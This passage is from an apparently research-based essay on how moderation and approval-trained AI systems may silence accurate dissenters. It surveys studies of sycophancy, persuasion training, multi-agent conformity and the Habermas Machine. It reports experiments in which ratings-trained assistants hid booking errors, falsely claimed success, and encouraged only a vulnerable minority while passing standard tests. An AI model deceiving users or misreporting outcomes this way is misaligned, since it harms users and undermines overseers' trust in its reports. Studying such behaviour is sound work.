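Underrepresented groups can lose in the opposite way, when posts they want removed stay up. For *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), 16,221 people in the United States judged whether comments should be removed. Several people judged each comment, so the researchers could compare how different groups reacted to the same text. The paper concludes that uneven representation among the people supplying judgements leaves groups unequally protected from what they perceive as toxic. Whether a comment is "likely to make someone leave" depends on who the raters imagine leaving.

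Some tools react mainly to particular words. The live-streaming site Twitch offers an automated chat filter called AutoMod. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up isolated streaming accounts and sent the filter more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. Up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets got through. When the researchers added slurs to such messages, AutoMod removed every one of those messages.

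A filter like that would probably allow both the bookkeeper's arithmetic and a politely worded lie about the treasurer's boat. It might remove a true post that quoted the slur someone had shouted at its author. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services flag some acceptable speech about social groups and miss some hateful speech about them. Some accounts of racism may therefore be flagged because of their vocabulary rather than their unwelcome message. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the same account is flagged with and without the offensive words, and how often a welcome post with the same vocabulary is flagged.

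### Whose posts come down, and for what

Researchers outside the platforms rarely see removal logs, so Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed 909 US adults for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*. They deliberately included many people from racial, gender and sexual minorities, as well as extra conservatives. Asked whether a site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with", 29% reported losing content and 12% reported losing an account.

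Transgender people were the most likely to report having content removed (46%, against 26% of cisgender people). After adjusting for age, income, education and other traits, the researchers found that transgender people had 3.2 times cisgender people's odds of losing content, and conservatives had 1.8 times political moderates' odds. Black respondents did not differ clearly from white respondents on content removals, but had 2.5 times their odds of losing an account.

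To find out what the sites had removed, the team read longer answers from 207 people who belonged to at least one of these three groups. The table shows how many of them described each kind of removed content. Some people belonged to more than one group.

| Removed content | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66 people) | Black (100 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false claims | 14 | 2 | 3 |
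| Removed as "adult" despite following the rules | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Criticism or insults aimed at a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Racial justice or experiences of racism | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Many of the conservatives' removed posts seemed to break the sites' rules, including pornography, hate speech and false claims about Covid-19. One man had written that he hated LGBT people and insisted that his post was "just truth". His complaint shows why a platform can't identify accurate dissenters by asking who feels silenced for telling the truth.

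The transgender participants' removals seem to have included more mistakes. Tumblr removed one person's post about being gay as adult content, and Facebook took down a link to an educational blog about surgery. These mistakes harmed the people affected, but most of the posts were not warnings. The last two rows of the table come closest to unwelcome testimony, but they cover at most 28 of the 207 participants, and the second-to-last row mixes criticism with insults. Political content was the most common kind of removal overall, and the three groups reported it at similar rates (21% to 24%).

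The participants' answers allow one rough check on whether the removed posts were false. Seventeen participants described removed posts that the researchers judged clearly false, while four had lost posts labelled as misinformation that the researchers could not classify. On those figures, most posts removed as misinformation were false. But the researchers saw only participants' descriptions, not the posts or the removal records, and the researchers acknowledge that they are all politically liberal. Some posts also made forecasts, which moderators can't verify on the day they appear. One participant, for example, had shared a claim that 2% of children returning to school would catch the virus.

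Participants attributed 68% of the content removals to the platform itself and about 23% to a fellow user acting as a moderator. They mostly could not tell what had prompted the decision. Three people blamed organized mass reporting, which would let a hostile group get posts it disliked removed without persuading anyone that they were false.

Haimson and colleagues cite earlier research that companies sometimes train moderators to consider a post's popularity before removing it, so racist posts with many likes are less likely to come down. They also recount press reports about a new moderation system that Facebook proposed for Instagram in 2019. Facebook's own researchers found that the system was 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users' accounts. The researchers' superiors stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.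 The reports do not establish that the system had learned to protect satisfaction or retention.

### Low-star reviews and donations

Shops have a reason to hide criticism, since a higher average rating helps sell a product. In January 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that the clothing retailer Fashion Nova would pay $4.2 million to settle a case about its reviews. The FTC alleged that the company used software that published four- and five-star reviews automatically and held lower ones for approval. From late 2015 until November 2019, according to the complaint, Fashion Nova approved none of the hundreds of thousands of reviews it held.

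An invented example shows how such a filter changes a rating. Suppose 100 customers review a coat. Sixty give it five stars, 15 give four, five give three, ten give two and ten give one. The true average is 4.05 stars. Publishing only the four- and five-star reviews raises the displayed average to 4.8 and hides complaints, such as that the seams split in the first week.

People chose that threshold, and the software applied it without learning which reviews hurt sales. Like Amazon's list of blocked words, the case is therefore evidence about owners' incentives. The FTC also did not have to show that each hidden review was accurate, because its complaint was that the company had misled shoppers by presenting the published reviews as the views of everyone who had submitted one.

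A later, general FTC rule, which took effect in October 2024, prohibits a business from implying that the reviews on its site represent most or all of those submitted if it is withholding some because they are negative. It also bans using unfounded legal threats, physical threats or intimidation to prevent or remove a negative review. These provisions protect low ratings whether or not the customer is right. That suits a product page, where shoppers can compare many opinions, but readers of a forum with one bookkeeper and one false accuser have much less to compare.

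No published study appears to have measured what happens to critical voices in a system optimized for donations. Research on flags and reviews doesn't fill that gap, because a donor who dislikes a warning might still donate.

A charity could test the first link by showing a warning to a random half of its members and comparing donations, but a small one would struggle to learn much. Suppose 2% of the forum's 1,000 members normally donate in a given week, or about ten people in each half. The drop would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if two or fewer people donated in the half that saw the warning. Software learning from a single warning on this forum would have the same trouble telling a real loss from chance, although it could learn more by pooling data from many warnings or charities.

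## Language models trained on approval, sales and votes

Chat assistants allow a clearer test of the second link, whether an optimizer learns people's dislike of unwelcome truths and starts leaving those truths out. They learn from many thousands of ratings, whereas one small forum provides very little training data, and researchers can compare the same model before and after training.

### Do rewards favour agreement?

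Shapira and colleagues compared how reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake and answers that correct it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user disputed the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

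Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts. If the covariance theorem is right, optimization should make an assistant more honest on those prompts and less honest on the rest. The researchers sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, then tested this prediction with best-of-N selection. As N grew, agreement with the false belief became more common where the reward favoured it and rarer where the reward favoured correction. Some match was likely because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. But they calculated the gaps from a different model's answers, so the pattern was not limited to one set of texts.

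Across all prompts combined, the model also agreed with false beliefs more often after reinforcement learning than before it. This can happen even when correcting false beliefs earns more reward on most prompts. Suppose an assistant initially agrees with 20% of false beliefs. Training raises this rate to 60% on the 35% of prompts where agreement earns more reward, and lowers it to 5% on the rest. The overall rate rises to about 24%, because a behaviour that starts out uncommon has more room to grow than to shrink.

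Reward models learn from people's choices between answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen among two or more answers, and graded how agreeable each answer was. In two datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, Community Alignment, the difference was only 1.5 points. In all three, the preferred answer and its rival were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

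The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose developers recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The charity's members would also rate answers to their own questions, so their votes might look more like Chatbot Arena's.

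### How much does training on approval add?

A language model may learn to be agreeable before anyone rates its answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and were then trained on preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On one test, it made two of the three models less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected.

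These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and they learned from preferences by methods that need no separate reward model. A company that trains a large assistant intensively to maximize a reward might get a different result. Still, the study makes it risky to assume that a sycophantic assistant became that way through training on approval. It may have imitated agreeable examples that its developers chose.

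Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment that changed only the reward. They selected 20 desirable values, including supportiveness and social harmony. For each, a language model wrote one set of scoring instructions that rewarded the value and another that rewarded its opposite. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well under each set.

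After 1,000 training steps, every copy rewarded for one of the values wrongly agreed with users more often than the copy rewarded for its opposite. The averages were 39.9% and 36.9%. This gap grew with training, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points after 1,000. For social harmony, the closest of these values to a community's cohesion, the gap reached 4 points.

The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the researchers' request had not mentioned agreement. The language model that wrote the instructions had already treated harmony and correction as conflicting, so the small model did not have to learn this on its own. This resembles Amazon's word list, with software in the managers' place. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce the effect. With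 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

### Training on sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience instead of a single user. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 audience members with different biographies. Each simulated member read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

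The researchers used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. Text feedback did this and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, which might reveal why a message had worked. The models had instructions to stay truthful. A third language model, GPT-4o, then compared their messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles.

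The table gives the results for text feedback. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
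| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but from a low base. The 188.6% increase in disinformation cited in the paper's abstract is Qwen's social media result, and it amounts to about 49 flagged posts instead of 17 across 1,024 articles. One flagged post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article had reported at least 78. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs a gain from one training method with a rise in deception from the other, so the table is a better guide. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, which shows that gaining an audience's approval does not always reduce accuracy.

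The simulated audience predicted real people's preferences among sales pitches quite well. In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. El and Zou did not repeat this check for campaign statements or social media posts.

The simulation is weaker evidence about deception. When the researchers described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. The simulated audience also saw only the messages, so it couldn't check a death toll against an article, whereas the charity's members can check the published accounts. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented facts. The comparison models also received no extra training of any kind, so part of the change could have come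 from further training itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

The experiment also doesn't directly test the bookkeeper's problem. It used GPT-4o to detect false or harmful statements that the models had added, so it could miss a warning that they had left out. For example, a sales pitch can omit a known fault without including any false statements.

### Telling users apart

An older experiment did measure omission. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error from the booking tool. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, and the assistant learned to stop mentioning it. Instead, it told them the booking had succeeded or tried to talk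 them out of the trip.

The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant instead steered more users away from booking. Users gave their ratings before they could find out that they had no ticket. Feedback given in hindsight might reduce this problem.

In a second task, users talked about problems such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but 2% rewarded the assistant for encouraging them. The assistant learned to recognize that 2% from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sound advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the assistant scored no differently after this training than before.

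This ability matters for dissenters because they are also a small group with recognizable habits. The bookkeeper would give a low rating to an assistant that told her the accounts were fine, while loyal members would rate it highly. An assistant trained on both sets of ratings could learn to give her the true figures and reassure everyone else, and it would pass if she tested its honesty. If her public posts were followed by bad ratings, it might also learn to divert her, for example by suggesting that she write privately to the treasurer. Williams and colleagues tested neither possibility.

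Averages would hide either kind of treatment. If an assistant misled 20 of the forum's 1,000 members in 80% of their conversations, and all members used it equally often, an audit of all conversations would find a problem in only 1.6% of them.

Later work found that many newer models adjust to the person asking, even without special training to exploit ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. All 14 wrongly agreed with the user more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user had little effect.

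Even without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. These users were synthetic, and the experiment cannot show which stage of training produced the difference. Still, the result suggests that loyal members would hear less about the missing money than sceptical members would.

### Real users' ratings

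In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the changes were released together, we cannot tell from this account how much the ratings contributed.

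Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the user figures and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A satisfaction metric outweighed an accurate warning here, but the optimizer was a team of people, and the warning was vague because the testers had not named sycophancy as the problem.

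Meta avoided rewarding its models directly for users' reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was to make people chat more. The team trained smaller models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons:

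- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.
- The balance of good and bad ratings varied between types of chat, so a model could predict ratings by recognizing the type of chat instead of judging the answer.
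- The predictions relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two would also count against many warnings, which tend to begin with an awkward question and rarely end a conversation pleasantly.

Meta optimized Version 12 too heavily for a learned reward. The model beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons when scored by a reward measure based on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% when scored by one based on internal conversations. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta then tried to keep such win rates below 65%, and used predicted reactions only to help select training examples.

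Meta noticed the problem because engagement fell. If people chat longer with a character that never contradicts them, the same check would give no warning. Across the 15 versions, the share of preachy answers fell from about 25% to under 18%, while the share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Users may well have welcomed both changes, but neither figure measures whether the characters still corrected people's mistakes.

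Not every change in the models came from the reward. In one test, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer, because it copied the style of earlier messages. An assistant on a cheerful forum could pick up the members' tone in the same way, even if nobody rewarded cheerfulness.

Users also differ in what they want. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Many users found constant praise irritating. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, suggested weak ideas to see whether it would object, and it did not. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation. People who post about flattery are probably not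 typical users, so the study does not show which group's ratings would dominate in training.

### How sycophantic current models are

Some models are much more sycophantic than others. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the rate of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across models when they had no user profile. The lowest rate shows that a developer can almost eliminate the behaviour, at least on one set of test messages.

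*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar spread among 17 models. Gemini-3-Flash reversed its stance on 5.3% of topics, while Mistral-7B, a much older and smaller model, did so on 55.7%. Models with higher scores on the LMArena leaderboard, which are based on users' votes between competing answers, tended to reverse less often. This suggests that a model doesn't have to give in to users to win their approval. But the paper uses the scores as a measure of capability, and users also like more capable models for other reasons, so giving in might still win votes between two equally capable models.

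A single question can miss sycophancy that develops over a conversation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models by having a simulated user put pressure on each over five messages, for example by insisting, pleading or claiming expertise. It scored separately whether the model kept to the evidence and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings. All eight models had trouble doing both. They tended to give in under sustained pressure, and they became cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. The experiments on bad news suggest that people already tend to dislike whoever delivers it, so a cold correction may do little good.

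The researchers deliberately made these conversations difficult. They wrote two versions of each scenario and, if only one made a separate test model fail, kept that one. The results therefore show that current models can still fail under pressure, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

### From staying silent to silencing someone else

All these systems changed their own statements to users. The bookkeeper worries that software will stop other members from hearing her. None of the experiments gave a model control over another person's post or account, and a model that avoids contradicting its user might still pass on someone else's warning accurately.

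A sycophantic assistant could still damage her standing when other members ask it about her. Some tests already involve an absent third person. In an example that Pulipaka and colleagues use to explain their scoring, a team leader wants to accuse a colleague, without evidence, of deliberately missing a deadline, and an assistant can fail by agreeing. One of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used includes personal disputes told from each side in turn, and a sycophantic model tells both people that they are in the right.

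Suppose the forum's assistant behaves like that. The bookkeeper asks about the missing $69,000, and the assistant tells her that her suspicions are reasonable. Then 900 loyal members ask whether her post is unfair to the treasurer, and the assistant says yes to each of them. It has treated everyone alike, and nobody has rewarded it for discrediting her, yet it has sided against her in 900 conversations and with her in one. The result would be the same if her sums were wrong. The experiment with two copies of the forum could show whether training on satisfaction makes this worse, if researchers also compared what each copy's assistant tells members who ask about the planted posts.

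## Experiments on machines that combine or guide a group's views

Software on the charity's forum can't easily check whether the bookkeeper's sums are right. But puzzles and exam questions have known answers, so researchers who give them to a group of language models can check whether a member with the right answer persuades the others, gives in or loses the vote. Other researchers have built software that drafts a group's joint statement or chairs its discussion, and some of it learns from the members' approval.

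### How models debate

In multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents, usually three of them, had to work out every character's role from what the characters said. Each debate had four steps:

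1. Each agent privately assigns a role to every character.
2. The agents take turns arguing about one character.
3. Each agent decides whether to change its answer for that character, and the group moves on to the next.
4. After the last character, the software takes a majority vote on each role, and a separate model breaks any ties.

Debate raised accuracy from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters, and from 3% to 36% on puzzles with eight. Accuracy gained most from agents abandoning a wrong majority view, but such changes were fairly rare. Agents that began a round in a correct majority were still right at the end more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority ended up right in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and only 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams.

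Those last three figures measure how often members of a wrong majority change their minds, not how often a correct dissenter gives in. Agents in a minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

### Persuasion and conformity

An agent may change its answer because of an argument, because the others disagree with it, or because someone asked it to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

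This produced 5,200 cases, one for each agent and question. In 37% of them, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. A study without that comparison could have mistaken many of these changes for social influence. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing answers without the reasoning, which the researchers call strict conformity. In others, the agent switched only once it could read the reasoning, which is closer to persuasion.

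| Type of switch | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict conformity | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reading the reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong, and reading the reasoning did slightly worse. The second row contains only agents that had already resisted the bare answers, so the comparison does not show that arguments are worse than peer pressure. The arguments also did not improve the group's majority vote, which was right on 77.35% of all questions whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Between those two conditions, 107 group answers changed from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

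One test resembles the bookkeeper's position. It used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peers were right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The first correct peer raised the agent's accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the second raised it by another 47. The bookkeeper might do better if she privately convinced one respected member before posting.

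A false claim can also be more persuasive when it comes with an explanation. On questions chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer only stated the answer, and 87% when the peer added a plausible but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were harder to mislead, but they too adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with the explanation. The member spreading the rumour about the treasurer's boat would probably be more persuasive if they added a believable story.

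Hao and colleagues then tried to reduce conformity. They predicted which agents were most likely to switch and instructed the top fifth to think independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points in that group, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. The instruction helped only when the researchers used the answer key to pick agents that had started out right, in which case accuracy rose by 14.6 points among those at highest risk.

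### Agents that give in but still represent the premise

When an agent changes its answer, the new answer does not show whether the agent has lost the knowledge behind the old one. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for that knowledge inside four open models. They used two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. The researchers call Spain the bridge, and nobody in the conversation mentions it. The agent answers once alone, then again after three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The psychologist Solomon Asch used a similar set-up with people in the 1950s.

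A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, h, to the next. An older tool, the logit lens, translates a middle layer's list into words as if it came from the last layer. Ni and Zou mainly used the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the list by a matrix:

J = average of ∂h(last layer)/∂h(this layer)

This matrix estimates how a small change in the layer's numbers would change those in the last layer. The lens therefore picks up words that the model is close to producing, even if it never outputs them. The researchers applied it just as the agent began its second answer and checked whether the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked words or word pieces, out of at least 128,000. The score is the rate at which the real bridge appeared there minus the rate for an unrelated bridge. A score of 1 would mean that the real bridge always appeared and the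 unrelated one never did, while 0 would mean that they appeared equally often.

For each model, the researchers used a separate set of questions to choose the layers, question types and hypotheses, and preregistered these before collecting any test data. They changed the rule for choosing layers from one model to the next, but recorded each change before the test. They also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden, in case an agent that gave in was working backwards from that answer.

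| Model | Gave in | Bridge score after giving in | Gave in with first answer hidden | Bridge score with first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's answer still internally represented the premise behind their own answer, called the bridge. The logit lens detected almost none of this, with scores of 0.06 or less. When the first answer was hidden, all four models represented the bridge, so they must have been able to work it out again from the question. Hiding the answer also increased how often Qwen3.5-4B gave in, from 8% to 89%. A designer could therefore change how much an agent conforms by choosing whether it sees its own earlier answer.

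In a further experiment, the researchers strengthened the bridge inside agents that had given in. This made the smaller Qwen model's original answer its most likely next output in 41% of trials, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model (19% against 9%) and absent in the other two models.

Ni and Zou stress that representing a premise is not the same as believing the conclusion. The method also works only on facts that a model knows thoroughly, which made up between 3% and 9% of the main collection. When three copies of a model debated freely, a vote based on these internal readings was no more accurate after the first round of debate than a vote based on what the agents said.

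These three studies show conformity among agents rather than suppression learned by an optimizer. During the experiments, nobody rewarded the agents for agreeing, and no software reduced a dissenter's reach. Earlier training may have made the agents agreeable, as it can make a single assistant sycophantic, but none of the studies varied that training. A majority vote does discard the minority's answer, but under a rule that people wrote.

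### Learning when to overturn a vote

Software can also learn to preserve a correct minority answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three agents from different companies debate 1,754 benchmark questions for two rounds. The agents finished split two to one on 686 questions. The lone agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%), so majority voting discarded the correct answer in those cases.

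The program, also called Minority Sentinel, takes 22 inputs from the record of each split debate:

- Ten describe how the agents behaved, such as whether the lone agent held its position, which side introduced new arguments, and how often others endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes. Two of these, the winning margin and the number of different final answers, never vary in a two-to-one split, and removing all four did not reduce the gain.
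- Eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the reasoning without seeing the correct answer. It notes, for example, whether the lone agent found an error in the majority's logic.

The training label is 1 if the lone agent's answer matches the benchmark's answer key and 0 otherwise. A standard method based on decision trees learns from these examples to estimate the probability that the lone agent is right. The program overturns the vote only when this probability exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold for each of the six benchmarks to get the largest net gain while preserving at least 95% of the majority's correct decisions.

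| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| Let GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o made more wrong reversals than correct ones, which He and colleagues attribute to blind spots it shares with the debating models. Minority Sentinel was much more cautious and left 136 of the 175 correct lone agents outvoted. Its gain may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose its thresholds using the same predictions they used to score it. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.1 points.

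Three of the nine wrong reversals involved ambiguous questions. In the other six, the majority was clearly right, but the lone agent held firm and offered seemingly independent arguments, much as correct lone agents do. A stubborn, articulate false accuser on the forum might fool the program in the same way.

This learned system protects some accurate dissenters because its developers trained it on correctness instead of approval. To copy it, the charity would need records of many past disputes that an auditor had settled. The surprisingly popular rule, another way to find correct minorities, needs no such records. The program's three most-used inputs also depend on how often others endorsed each side's reasoning, and the bookkeeper may have no endorsements.

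### The Habermas Machine

A better test of the charity's problem is a system trained on approval. Google DeepMind built one and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

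1. About five people each write a private opinion on a policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, given that person's opinion.
4. The software combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the leading drafts to the group, whose members rank them for real.
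5. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement, and the machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements for another vote.

The reward model was trained on earlier participants' rankings, and the drafting model was trained on statements that participants had rated highly, so the whole system was optimized for endorsement. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were non-professionals with some training, and they could earn a generous bonus for winning.

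To test whether the machine neglected minorities, the researchers used software to score how far each text agreed or disagreed with a policy, then estimated how strongly the majority's and minority's opinions influenced the group statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave the minority more influence than its size alone would have. Participants preferred the revised statement in roughly two-thirds of direct comparisons.

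This is evidence that systems rewarded for approval do not always learn to sideline dissenters. The machine gave the minority more weight and won more approval by doing so. Its design may explain why. Each person's predicted ranking counts equally, a group of five cannot easily ignore one or two unhappy members, and everyone can object before the final version. The charity's software instead adds up the satisfaction of 1,000 members, without any step for collecting the bookkeeper's corrections.

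People's own opinions still tended to move towards the majority. In groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge in this way.

The experiment cannot show whether accurate dissenters benefited, because the policy questions had no answer key. The machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions. Their measure also tracks which side a statement leans towards, not whether it includes a particular fact. A statement that "some members would welcome more openness about the accounts" could appear to give the bookkeeper's view fair weight while leaving out the missing $69,000.

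The researchers found similar levels of endorsement and convergence when they repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the UK population. In Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, members of the original team warn that optimizing for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and merging the results in two further stages. Suppose each of the three stages gave the minority 1.24 times its proportional weight, as the revised statements did (0.36/0.29). The bookkeeper's weight in the final statement would be 0.19% instead of 0.1%, so her warning could still easily disappear.

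Ordinary language models add to this worry. In a case study from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and each writer said whether their own view was a minority one. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The Habermas Machine's good result may therefore depend on its small groups, its simulated election or its round of critiques, and may not apply to all software that summarizes what a community thinks.

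Critics also question the machine's goal. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the machine's results show only that it can write statements people rank highly, whereas deliberation succeeds through its effect on people's understanding. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus.

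### Software that chairs a discussion

A facilitator leaves the group to form its own view but influences who speaks and when the discussion ends. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed excerpts from online and spoken discussions to human experts and six open language models, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. The experts usually preferred to stay out. The models chose to intervene far more often and relied more on positive reinforcement, such as thanking people for their contributions. The models already had these tendencies, since nobody trained them on the groups' reactions.

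Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, did train a facilitator on such reactions. They first recorded 144 three-person groups, each with an AI facilitator that followed expert-written instructions. Every group discussed a policy, negotiated how to divide some money and tried to agree on a charity to receive a donation. One language model then extracted lessons from the transcripts, participants' ratings and outcomes, and another turned them into a playbook of rules. A third, the judge, compared what the facilitator would do under the new and previous playbooks, and the system removed rules that repeatedly did badly. The researchers had checked the judge's choices against those of human annotators.

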